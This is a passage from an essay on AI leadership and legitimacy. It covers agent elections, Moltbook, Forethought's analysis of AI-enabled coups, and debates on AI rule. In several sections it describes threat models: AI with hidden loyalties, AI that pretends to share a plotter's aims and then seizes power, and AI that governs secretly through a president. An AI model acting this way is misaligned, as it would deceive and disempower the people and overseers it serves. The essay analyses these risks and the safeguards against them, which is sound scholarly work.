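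Some structure may still help. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues against giving agents fixed roles, but it reports that agents with almost total autonomy scored 0.503 for quality, compared with 0.724 for agents working within some limits. It recommends that only humans decide an AI organisation's mission and values, which would leave the first function of leadership with people.

### Prophets on Moltbook

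In all of these experiments, researchers created the leader's job. Leadership can also arise among agents with no assigned roles. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes incidents in which some agents came to direct others, although this sometimes broke down into conflict. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, is a much larger setting. Within two days it had a religion called Crustafarianism, whose founding post announced that "63 Prophet seats remain".

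People were probably behind much of this apparent charismatic leadership among machines. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Other investigators found that people could post as any agent.

Li estimated human involvement from the timing of posts. The agents' software activates them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent that no one prompts should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1, which suggests that a person was prompting it.

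Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and looked autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1 and looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, including the religion and a series of anti-human manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous account. The religion's founder posted irregularly. Crustafarian content fell from 0.51% to 0.18% after a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents.

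These percentages are rough, because a person can schedule posts at regular intervals and an agent may post irregularly when it only sometimes has something to say. Li uses the shutdown to validate the method, but gives conflicting accounts of whether human-operated or autonomous agents came back first. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone cannot show how much of the activity humans prompted. Even the autonomous agents had human-written configuration files, which, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

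The forum Moltbook had more than two million registered agents, but few seem to have followed anyone for long. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the most influential accounts changed from day to day, and that agents did not go on to write posts more like those they had commented on. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which did not agree with each other.

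### Why an election might help

Elections could help a group of AI agents for at least three reasons. Models learn from human writing, in which people usually accept the winner of a vote, so the models may do the same. Voting may select better plans. It may also make a plan common knowledge, meaning every agent knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

AgentElect's results support the second explanation best. Voters preferred candidates who wanted to preserve the lake, and groups did about as well when the researchers appointed such a leader. If being elected gave a leader much extra influence, appointed prosocial leaders should have done worse. However, agents with appointed leaders may have thought that they had elected them too, because in a sample from a run with a fixed leader called Julia, a fisher's memory includes the line "I voted for Julia". The stronger evidence against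 the first explanation is that fixed managers did better than elected ones in the game with fines.

Common knowledge could explain much of the difference between having a leader and having none. A leader's agenda reaches the fishers before the first harvest, whereas a leaderless group can talk only afterwards. All the leaderless groups of 20 agents emptied the lake in the first month, before they could agree on a limit. An anonymous notice suggesting 2.5 tons each might have prevented this. Seyedin and colleagues report that communication was also critical for sustaining the resource in the original GovSim, which had no elections.

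*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) varied what players knew about a leader in a simulated Mars colony. Either everyone knew who the leader was, only the leader knew, or everyone except the leader knew. In all three versions, colonies survived less often under leaders who cared more about others, the opposite of the pattern at the lake. Faulkner and colleagues relay the suggestion that selfish leaders were better at pressing others to contribute to the colony's upkeep. The experiment does not directly test the third explanation, because it varied what players knew about the leader, not what they knew about a plan.

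A better experiment would give every group of fishers the same plan, say a limit of 5 tons each, and vary how they receive it. The plan would come from an elected leader in some groups, an appointed leader in others, an anonymous notice to everyone in a third set, and private messages that did not mention the other recipients in a fourth. Comparing the first two sets would show the effect of the election, and comparing the last two would show the effect of common knowledge.

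### Whether AI agents can regard a leader as legitimate

Descriptive legitimacy depends on what followers believe, and it is debatable whether AI agents believe anything. List's functional test avoids this problem. Suppose a follower obeys any order from an elected leader but ignores the same orders from the candidate that lost. Treating the follower as if it believed in the winner's right to command would then predict its behaviour well. In this sense legitimacy could exist among AI agents, though none of these experiments has shown that it does.

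People learn whom to obey from parents, schools and laws, so the objection that AI agents obey only because developers trained them to or a prompt tells them to is not decisive. The coders in Srinivasan's teams kept so closely to their assigned tasks that they resembled Weber's officials, who owe obedience only within the scope of an office.

The more important difference is that someone else can easily change whom an agent obeys. An operator can probably make a coding agent take orders from a different manager by editing a few lines of its prompt. A king could not transfer his subjects' loyalty so easily. Legitimacy constrains human leaders because followers can withdraw it. If a leader's backer writes the followers' instructions, the leader has much less need to earn their acceptance.

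The project managers in these teams therefore had at most delegated legitimacy, from the researchers who set up the hierarchy. AgentElect's leaders are a partial exception because other agents chose them, although the researchers created the office and scheduled the votes. Julia might count as a legitimate authority by Raz's standard, since fishers who accepted a sensible quota generally did better than those who judged alone. However, it is odd to say that the fishers did better when they are AI agents with no use for the fish.

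Researchers could test for legitimacy by having a good leader, such as Julia, lose an election and continue to issue quotas. If the agents stopped following Julia even though its plan was still the best available, its authority would have come from the vote. If they kept to the plan, they had probably followed Julia because its advice was good.

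## AI-enabled coups

It is easy to change whom an AI agent obeys, so if an army or a ministry relied on AI, whoever wrote the AI's instructions might be able to take over the country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) forecasts that one person or a small group could do this even in an established democracy. No such coup has happened, so the evidence comes from arguments about future technology and from the history of ordinary coups and revolts.

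### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Even dictators depend on other people. A president who wants to dissolve parliament needs soldiers to surround the building, officials to keep the government running and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. One of Forethought's examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when two senior justice officials left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. (A third official carried out the order.)

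AI could remove this check by doing the work instead. Forethought is concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Developers could train an AI soldier to obey one person, whereas a ruler has to earn and keep the loyalty of human soldiers. After the coup, the new ruler could even replace the allies who helped carry it out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise argues that a dictator with a totally loyal automated army and police force could suppress uprisings and stay in power.

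Forethought identifies three risk factors and recommends safeguards against each.

| Risk factor | How it could help a coup | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to the leaders of institutions | Military or government AI obeys a leader even when the orders are illegal | Train AI to follow the law, and divide command of military AI among several people |
| Hidden loyalties | AI appears to serve an institution but secretly serves someone else | Let independent auditors examine models and their training data, and buy military AI from several developers |
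| Exclusive access | A few people have much better AI than everyone else | Share capabilities with legislators, auditors and employees, and avoid merging all development into one project |

AI systems could become loyal to a leader without anyone plotting it. In one scenario, an army facing a foreign rival hurries to deploy robots. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but do not make clear which takes priority. The robots may then obey some illegal orders.

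Hidden loyalties would take more skill. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put one into a prominent AI system without anybody noticing. It would become easier if AI systems did most of the work of developing their successors, because a chief executive could then order the AI systems to do it without involving any employees. Exclusive access would also make detection harder, because auditors would have weaker AI than the people they were auditing.

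The safeguards have weaknesses. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may both claim to have the law on their side. If AI soldiers always deferred to one authority, such as the president or a committee of judges, that authority could use them to stage a coup. A leader might also remove the safeguards before seizing power. Forethought replies that a government cannot unilaterally change its contract with an AI company, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

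If developers trained AI soldiers to obey only lawful orders, a ruler would need legal authority to command them. This resembles Weber's legal ground of legitimacy. Whether an AI army freed a ruler from the need for legitimacy would therefore depend on what its developers had trained it to obey.

### Why coups succeed

About half of all coups fail. Singh's *Seizing Power* studied 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and concluded that a coup is a coordination game among officers, who mostly want to be on the winning side. According to Australian Outlook's review, Singh thinks plotters win by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, which he calls "making a fact". The organiser did the same for the tenants with the legal claim, but did not need to lie.

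The bluff does not always work. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that several coups, including the 2016 attempt against President Erdoğan of Turkey, failed even though the plotters controlled national broadcasting.

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) model the coordination game mathematically in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*. Suppose an officer who joins a coup gains b if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, while an officer who stays out neither gains nor loses. Joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 1/(1 + b). In the simplest version of the model, where officers have very good information about how strong the government is, the coup succeeds if the share of the forces it needs is no more than b/(1 + b). This limit is half of the forces when b is 1 and three quarters when b is 3.

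The model does not include AI, but it is easy to extend. Suppose that b is 1, that toppling the government takes 70% of the forces, and that 40% of the forces are robots that obey the plotters. The plotters then need another 30%, which is half of the human officers. An officer at the tipping point considers every level of turnout among the other officers equally likely and so puts the chance of success at one half, which is just enough to make joining worthwhile. Without the robots, the plotters would need 70% of the officers, so the chance of success would be only 30% and the officers would stay out.

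| Composition of the forces | Largest share the plotters can need and still succeed |
|---|---|
| All human | 50% |
| 40% robots that obey the plotters | 70% |
| 40% robots that refuse to join | 30% |

Robots would help coup plotters by fighting for them and by persuading human officers that the coup will succeed. But robots that refused to join would protect the government to the same extent, which is a reason to take the safeguards seriously. The figures are only illustrative, and the laboratory research Baker and colleagues cite gives limited support to the theory behind the model.

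Coup attempts have become less frequent, while the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. Baker and colleagues point out that this could be due to stronger governments, weaker incentives to rebel or changes in what plotters know. An AI that improved the odds of success might reverse the decline in attempts, because plotters who now expect to fail would have more reason to try.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

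A ruler has to keep enough people satisfied to stay in power. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes the selectorate (everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader) from the winning coalition (the smallest group whose support the leader needs). It argues that leaders with larger coalitions put more emphasis on effective public policy.

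This is partly because a ruler can give each member of a smaller coalition more money. Suppose a ruler has €1 billion to spend on supporters. If the coalition has 10,000 members, each can receive €100,000. If it has 10 million, each can receive only €100, and the ruler would probably please them more by building hospitals. A ruler who replaced most of the army and civil service with AI would need a much smaller coalition, and would have less reason to build hospitals for everyone else. Melnick and Bueno de Mesquita add that leaders tend to deliver less as they become established.

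The evidence for this theory is mixed. In 2008 the political scientists Clarke and Stone found that coalition size often had no link with leaders' decisions, or the opposite link to the one predicted. It is also very hard to determine who is essential to a dictator. We therefore cannot say how much worse government would become if AI shrank the coalition. But the premise that rulers need some supporters does not depend on these measurements.

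### When soldiers change sides

Rulers with armies can still lose to unarmed crowds. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compares 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. When the government responded with violence, large-scale defections by its security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success.

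*Why Civil Resistance Works*, an E-International Relations review of the 2011 book that grew out of this research, gives a 60% increase in the probability of success, which looks much smaller. The two figures may be compatible, because the earlier one compares success with failure. It would move a campaign from even odds to about 4.4 to 1, raising its probability of success from 50% to roughly 82%, a relative increase of about 60%.

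If AI soldiers never defected, protesters would lose one of their best chances, but they would still have others. Defections occurred in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without them. Some governments fall because other groups stop cooperating. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) cites white business owners in South Africa, who backed the anti-apartheid movement after strikes and boycotts, and the labour unions and professional associations that helped bring down Sudan's president in 2019. To guard against this, a ruler would have to automate offices, factories and hospitals as well as the army. Forethought expects AI workers to make strikes ineffective eventually, but this would require much more automation than the coup itself.

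Protest has also become less effective even without AI soldiers. By Chenoweth's updated count, 51% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones that began and ended between 1900 and 2019 succeeded. Since 2010, those rates have fallen to less than 34% and 8%. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements, which have become smaller and rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. The average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but 1.3% after 2010.

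### Armies in 2026

The most obvious objection to the forecast is that armies still consist mainly of people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several AI-enabled drones that Russia and Ukraine have used against each other, and reports that commanders increasingly rely on AI for broader tactical decisions. But in 2026 humans still officially make the final decisions about whom to attack, and no head of state could surround a parliament with robots alone. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that the danger depended on AI far more capable than what existed then. AI has improved much since, but the first two risk factors also require governments and armies to put it in positions of trust.

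Military leaders may replace human operators with AI under pressure from their rivals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that they will conclude they should, because AI is faster and possibly cheaper. Human oversight may also become impractical as operations grow more complex. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each target makes the final decision only formally, as Albania's procurement experts would if they approved everything Diella recommended. The paper suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its *enemies* keep humans in control of their weapons, because a human can show compassion or disobey orders.

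### The powers a president already has

Another objection is that worries about robot armies are misplaced, because presidents already command the army and the police, and in an emergency their subordinates tend to follow orders of doubtful legality. Vladimir Putin and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan both concentrated power after winning elections. A president who moves gradually, with some legal justification for each step, needs few active supporters as long as opponents decide that resisting is too risky. AI could speed this up, but a president could begin without new weapons.

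This seems right about where the danger is greatest, and Forethought partly agrees. It counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that they have become less common, while concern has grown about leaders who dismantle checks on their power from within. Such a leader could use cheap AI labour to watch more people and enforce laws selectively against opponents, which now takes many officials. Established democracies may not be immune either. Journal of Democracy's *News & Updates* summarises Singh's view that coups are not becoming common again but that the norms against them are starting to erode.

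Legitimacy also matters more when a coup is carried out from existing office. Soldiers and officials would obey such a president because they recognised the office, and the president would rely on that legitimacy until AI had replaced enough of them to make it unnecessary.

### Power, parts and repair

Machines depend on people to run the power stations, make the chips and repair the drones, and these workers could strike or sabotage the equipment. Forethought expects robots to take over physical work as well. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production, but concedes that robots need significant technical progress before they can match humans at every task.

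Until then, these workers' leverage would depend on how long the new ruler needed them. A coup can be over in a day, before any drone runs out of spare parts. In the following weeks and months, though, the ruler would have to pay, threaten or persuade the repairers to keep working. If there were only a few hundred of them, the ruler could afford to pay each one very well. But each would also be harder to replace than an ordinary soldier and could do more damage by refusing to work, so the ruler would depend on a small coalition with a lot of bargaining power.

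### Whether the AI would be the leader

In most of these scenarios, the AI would be a follower rather than a leader. A general who used robots to seize power would set the objective, and the robots would help overcome resistance. Weber would call them instruments. The forecast is therefore mainly about human leaders who do not need human followers.

Power could also shift without anybody planning a coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how governments might come to depend on an AI company's systems for critical operations, which would give the company political power it had not set out to seize. But the people running the company would hold that power, unless they had lost control of the systems.

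An AI would be leading if it pursued power for a goal of its own. Forethought mentions that this could happen if a plotter staged a coup with AI systems that only pretended to share the plotter's aims. The coup might succeed at first, only for the systems to take power for themselves.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines what people would lose if AI systems seized power. The usual argument that they might try begins with the fact that money and influence are useful for almost any goal, so a system with a goal may have a reason to acquire them. Bales distinguishes three possible consequences:

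- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, meaning that they can get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they cannot get food or form relationships.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

These distinctions help separate a human coup from an AI takeover. A dictator with a robot army would dominate everyone else and might incapacitate many of them. But humanity as a species would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still be making the decisions.

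Power counts as domination only if it is illegitimate. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them, because they consent and the coach acts for their benefit. An AI with a similar relationship to its followers would not dominate them, however powerful it was. The legitimacy required is normative, so an AI could still dominate a population that it had tricked into approving of its rule.

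Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. Bales also guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. These are reasons to doubt that an AI will rule humanity, but they matter less for a coup in one country, because it would require much less power and a human could start it.

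### Power through human allies

Some people who worry about AI takeover argue that an AI could find an ambitious politician and help that person win, without needing a robot army or irresistible powers of persuasion. People have taken over countries with human followers before, so this is clearly possible. An AI could also support several allies and concentrate on those who did best. If it backed 20 politicians who each had an independent 5% chance of taking power, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

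The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. If journalists discovered one of these alliances, the other 19 politicians would come under suspicion. Political rivals also notice a successful tactic and respond to it, unlike a computer system with a fixed weakness. If those rivals had equally good AI advisers, the advantage might disappear, which is one reason Forethought wants developers to share strategic capabilities widely.

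There is some evidence that AI systems can win allies, such as the users who worked for the personas in Lopez's essay. But those users risked little compared with someone plotting to take over a state, and a single conversation with a chatbot has little lasting effect. An AI that advised a politician every day would have more influence. It might not need to deceive the politician, because candidates already want advice that helps them win.

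As with Miller and VIC, whether the AI leads depends on who prevails when it and the president disagree. A president who could switch to another company's model would be using an adviser, however good its advice. If the president depended on the AI to stay in office and followed it against his own judgement, the AI would be setting the country's objectives.

But the soldiers and officials would still be obeying the president, and many might refuse if they learned where the orders came from. The AI would not have delegated legitimacy, since people cannot accept the authority of a system they do not know about. It could perform all three functions of political leadership without any legitimacy of its own, but only while it kept its role secret and had a president whom people were willing to obey.

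## Whether leadership can last without legitimacy

An AI that governed through a president would still need soldiers and officials willing to obey that president. Many political thinkers believe that all lasting rule depends on people's beliefs, because weapons and money work only if other people cooperate. If they are right, an AI could perform the functions of political leadership without legitimacy for a time, but it would eventually have to gain legitimacy or lose control.

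### Why force is rarely enough

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the few govern the many with surprising ease, even though the many are stronger. He concluded that government rests on opinion alone. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

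Hume argues that fear cannot be the foundation of a ruler's power, because one man's bodily strength reaches only a few people. Everyone else fears a tyrant because they expect others to carry out his orders. Rewards cannot be the foundation either, since people look to a ruler for favours only once they expect him to have authority.

Besides belief in a government's legitimacy, Hume's "opinion" includes the belief that the government is useful and no worse than any other that people could easily set up. This second belief might keep a competent AI in power even if nobody thought it had a right to command. Its position would be less secure than a legitimate ruler's, because people who obeyed only for the benefits would have no reason to stay loyal when a rival offered more.

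In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt reached a similar conclusion from the history of revolutions. Unlike Weber, she used "power" to mean what people can do by acting together, and she contrasted it with violence, which relies on weapons and other tools. Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, so a shortage of weapons cannot explain why some governments fall. They fall when soldiers stop obeying orders, and then the weapons change hands, as they did within hours during the Hungarian Revolution. During the student protests in France in 1968, President de Gaulle left Paris at night to see his generals. Arendt thought he had to win their support with concessions, because he would not have needed to go if commands had been enough.

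Arendt claimed that no government has ever relied on violence alone, but she allowed that robot soldiers could change this by letting one man destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button. Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, applies the remark to AI and to authoritarian regimes that rely on violence. Arendt also doubted that popular support always defeats an obedient army. Bernstein, in *Violence*, quotes her judgement that Gandhi's methods would have ended in "massacre and submission" against Stalin or Hitler.

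Weber made a similar exception. A ruler and his guards may have so much in common, and their subjects may be so helpless, that the ruler can stop even pretending to be legitimate. Weber added that what binds the guards to the ruler still matters. The historical argument is therefore stronger for the people who enforce a ruler's orders, who have to be loyal, than for the rest of the population, most of whom may only need to be afraid.

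Rule without legitimacy may still be fragile. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) quotes David Beetham's argument that a regime without legitimacy needs much more coercion and has only one line of defence, so it can collapse very quickly. This weakness could go unnoticed for years. Arendt noted that governments with no real support have survived for long periods because nobody tested them.

### Whether people obey because rules seem fair

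Hume and Arendt mainly explained why governments survive or collapse. Margaret Levi, a political scientist, and Tom Tyler, a psychologist, have studied why ordinary people comply. Levi describes paying taxes as partly voluntary. People pay more willingly if they believe the government keeps its promises and their neighbours are paying too. Punishment still matters, partly because it reassures honest taxpayers that others are not cheating them.

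Tyler argues that people often obey because they think an authority's decisions are proper and that they ought to follow them. His best-known evidence comes from interviews with Chicago residents in the 1980s, in which people who regarded the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking everyday laws less often. According to Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), research in this tradition shows that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority explains them in a way that signals neutrality, respect and a willingness to listen.

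The main doubt about this evidence is whether legitimacy causes the obedience. Someone who often speeds may decide afterwards that the police are unfair, and a strict upbringing could make a person both respect the courts and obey the law. People who respect the law may also be more embarrassed to admit breaking it. Everyday offences such as littering also have low stakes, so we can learn little from them about whether people would give up a large part of their income because they thought a tax was fair.

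Tyler's research makes it plausible that fairness increases compliance, but it does not show that a government would collapse without fairness. An AI ruler could use this research to become more acceptable. It could listen to every citizen's complaint and explain every decision at length, which no human official has time to do, but people might still feel that nobody had listened to them.

### When inspections become cheap

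Suppose a government imposes a rule on a million people. Obeying costs each person 100, and the fine for disobeying is 1,000. Someone who cares only about money will obey if the chance of being caught is at least 10%, because a 10% chance of losing 1,000 costs 100 on average. The government therefore has to inspect 100,000 people, which costs 5 million if each inspection costs 50 and always detects an offence.

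Now suppose people think the government has a right to make the rule, and their sense of duty offsets 80 of the cost of obeying. The threat of a fine only has to outweigh the remaining 20, so a 2% chance of detection is enough. The table shows how much this saves the government, first with human inspectors and then with software that cuts the cost of an inspection to 1.

| | Chance of detection needed | Cost with human inspectors | Cost with software |
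|---|---|---|---|
| No sense of duty | 10% | 5,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Sense of duty worth 80 | 2% | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Saving from legitimacy | | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

Legitimacy cuts the cost of enforcement by four fifths in both cases, but with software there is much less to cut. A government that cared only about its budget would have spent up to 4 million on consultations, fair hearings and other ways of earning people's respect, but would spend no more than 80,000 with software. This is the best argument that AI weakens the need for legitimacy, and it applies equally to a human ruler with AI inspectors and to an AI ruler.

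A government could also reduce inspections by raising the fine. If the fine were 5,000, a 2% chance of detection would be enough to make people comply, even if they felt no duty to. But many people could not pay 5,000, and a fine that people cannot pay does not deter them in proportion to its size. Cheaper inspections avoid this problem.

Automated inspections can weaken a government's legitimacy if the software makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly fines 1% of the law-abiding people it inspects. Inspecting 20,000 of them would produce 200 wrongful fines. Since each inspection costs almost nothing, the government might as well inspect everybody, which would produce 10,000 wrongful fines in a country with a million law-abiding people. The people fined would have good reason to consider the government unfair.

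### What the calculation leaves out

An inspection identifies an offender but does not collect the fine. Software could take the money directly from the offender's bank account if the bank cooperated and the courts allowed it. Otherwise the government needs bailiffs and police officers, unless it automates their work too. Like Hume's guards, these officials need their own reasons to obey.

People can also hide information. Suppose offenders conceal evidence so well that inspections catch only one in twenty of the offenders inspected. Even if the government inspected the entire population, it would catch only 5% of offenders, half of what it needs. With the sense of duty, it needs to catch only 2%, so inspecting 40% of the population is enough. In this example, no saving on inspections can replace legitimacy. AI may get better at finding hidden evidence, but some information that governments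 need, such as a witness's memory of a crime, exists only in people's heads.

Fines also do little to encourage initiative. A teacher who only wants to avoid punishment can follow the timetable and ignore a struggling pupil, because no rule could describe everything a good teacher does. In *Examining a Benevolent Dictator Artificial Intelligence (BDAI) Takeover Scenario*, the essayist Micheline Rama points out that a completely obedient society would probably become inefficient, because identifying a problem is a kind of dissent. A ruler would lose less of this initiative if AI systems did most of the work, but those systems would also need to report bad news.

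The calculation assumes that each person decides alone, so its most serious omission may be joint revolt. Suppose the government inspects 100,000 people but can collect only 50,000 fines. If 100,000 people break the rule, inspectors catch about 10,000, and all of them pay. If everyone breaks it, inspectors catch 100,000, but the government can fine only half of them. The chance of paying falls to 5%, so disobeying costs 50 on average, less than the 100 that obeying costs.

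The same government could therefore face almost complete obedience or disobedience, because each person does better by doing what most others do. The tenants had the same coordination problem with their legal claim, and it explains how a regime with only one line of defence can collapse suddenly. A shared belief in the government's legitimacy protects it, because people who feel a duty to obey are harder to recruit into resistance. Automatic collection would also protect it, by removing the limit on fines, as would software that detected the organisers early.

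AI seems likely to weaken the need for legitimacy most where a government can see what people do and collect penalties automatically, as with road tolls, and least where the government depends on knowledge or effort that people can withhold. A ruler who wanted only obedience and revenue might manage without much legitimacy for a long time, but one who wanted good schools, honest witnesses and useful criticism would find it harder, at least while people still did this work.

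### Whether good results give a right to rule

An AI that stayed in power would not necessarily have a right to it. The most promising argument for such a right is Raz's, which depends on whether obedience helps people do what they already have reason to do. Suppose an AI decides how much water each farmer along a river may take during a drought. Every farmer wants the river to keep flowing, but none can see how much the others are taking. If the farmers come closer to this goal by treating the AI's quotas as binding than by relying on their own estimates, the AI passes Raz's test, even if nobody elected it or understands how it works.

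David Estlund objects that being right does not make anyone the boss, and he calls the mistake of thinking it does the "expert/boss fallacy". *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this objection to AI. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but that does not entitle the doctor to confiscate the patient's cigarettes. The farmers could likewise agree that the AI's quotas are excellent and still question its right to set them.

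Raz's test can answer part of this objection, because it requires more than expertise. A patient can give up smoking alone, but the farmers need one set of quotas that everybody follows. Two sensible plans could empty the river if half the farmers followed each. The farmers therefore have a reason to treat somebody's quotas as binding, but not necessarily the AI's. An elected water board could also issue a single set. Even if the board wasted slightly more water, the farmers might reasonably prefer it because they wanted to govern themselves.

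Raz's test could count people's wish to decide for themselves among the reasons they already have. But then the AI would have to respect that wish as well as produce good results. Estlund is right that superior knowledge alone gives an AI no right to rule. Raz's argument works best for a narrow task with a shared goal, such as keeping a river flowing. It helps much less if some farmers want to save the fish and others their crops, because they disagree about what the AI should achieve.

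People also have to be able to tell whether an authority serves them well. According to Rost, Raz limited his argument to authorities whose performance people can evaluate independently. The farmers can see whether the river has run dry. Citizens would find it much harder to evaluate an AI that ran their country's economy, because they would never see how another policy would have worked.

Rost thinks that this difficulty affects most theories of legitimate government, because they assume that rulers and citizens have roughly comparable minds. To see what happens without this assumption, Rost applies six tests to an imagined superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) with limited authority. The AI fails four of them. Better institutions might solve two of the failures, by keeping the AI within its mandate and ensuring that government could continue if the AI broke down. The other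 two problems, how to justify decisions to citizens who cannot follow the reasoning and how to avoid domination, would need new political theory. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that domination exists wherever a ruler could interfere with people arbitrarily, even if it never does.

The usual checks might also fail together. Courts, legislatures and auditors are supposed to be independent of each other so that one can catch what another misses, but their independence would not help if none of them understood the AI well enough to notice a bad decision.

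Rost may be too pessimistic about oversight. Most citizens cannot follow a central bank's models either, yet legislators can judge its record with help from other experts. Citizens might judge an AI ruler with help from a rival developer's AI systems. They would need some reason to trust those systems, but they would not have to understand every decision. Pettit's problem would remain unless people could also remove the ruler when those systems found something wrong.

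### Who answers for an AI's decisions

When a human minister makes a disastrous decision, people can demand an explanation, vote against the government and sometimes send the minister to prison. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into openness about decisions, an obligation to justify them, and penalties for bad ones. An AI could be very open about its decisions and answer questions about them at any time. Penalties are harder, because it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could penalize a program. People could retrain it or switch it off, but this would not punish whoever had given it a harmful goal.

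Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because no individual in it can be held responsible, and she thought it the most tyrannical form of government for that reason. Abiri likewise warns of "governance by no one" if automated decisions lack reasons, an identifiable author and a meaningful chance of review. Albania avoided part of this problem by making its prime minister legally responsible for Diella.

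Blame is harder to assign when an AI has influenced many small choices. Tumin and Edelmann (2025) argue in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* that it is no longer enough to ask who made a decision. We also have to ask who set the system's objectives, who chose its data and who designed the means of overriding it. A hospital's software, for example, could decide which patients doctors see first without giving anyone an order.

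In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They want checks and balances among all four, because some systems already exercise power in their own right. Treating systems as actors would draw attention to harms that no individual intended, but it could also let companies blame a system for results that their own managers had chosen. Any such arrangement would also need to hold the people who build and use the systems responsible.

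Citizens also need reasons they can understand. Abiri distinguishes AI decisions that are hard to explain because the system is complex from those that are hard to explain because a company keeps its workings secret. A law can require the company to disclose more, but a complex system would still be hard to explain. As substitutes for explanation, Abiri suggests publishing stable principles, sending people plain-language letters about important decisions, and giving them an impartial review. The review matters most, because an AI can write a convincing letter that does not give the real basis for its decision.

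Abiri argues more broadly that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. Social media platforms gave people many more ways to speak and organise, yet the public still asked why a few companies should set the rules for speech. This example supports Abiri's point that usefulness does not create legitimacy. But the largest platforms have survived years of this criticism, which suggests that an organisation can keep a great deal of power without legitimacy.

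Abiri proposes making AI more legitimate by having the public help write the principles that developers use to train it. People would then have a better reason to accept its decisions than a company's promise that it means well. Their acceptance would still depend on a human political process, and they could withdraw it if they came to think the process was unfair.

### Whether people would accept AI in place of politicians

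Surveys differ widely on how many people would accept political leadership by AI. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported one European survey, and The Jakarta Post (2026) cites another, by Spain's IE University. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed people in the UK and Japan in November 2024. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) covers 1,496 likely US voters under 40. The Collective Intelligence Project questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues.

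| Respondents | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Europeans (World Economic Forum) | AI making policy decisions instead of politicians | About 25% would prefer it |
| Europeans (The Jakarta Post) | Replacing some national members of parliament with an AI that had access to their data | 51% in favour |
| UK adults (Pickering and colleagues) | "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | Nearly 80% "do not support at all" |
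| US voters under 40 (Rasmussen Reports) | Giving an advanced AI authority over most public policy, if AI continues to improve | 41% support, 49% oppose |
| People in 69 countries (Collective Intelligence Project) | Their preferred way of making decisions in their community | 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them |

The wording probably explains much of the variation. The American question began with a statement that many Americans "are unhappy with the effectiveness" of their officials and politicians, which invites people to express dissatisfaction by choosing the AI. The European question with the 51% result was about replacing only some members of parliament. The British question mentioned robots, which may have put some people off.

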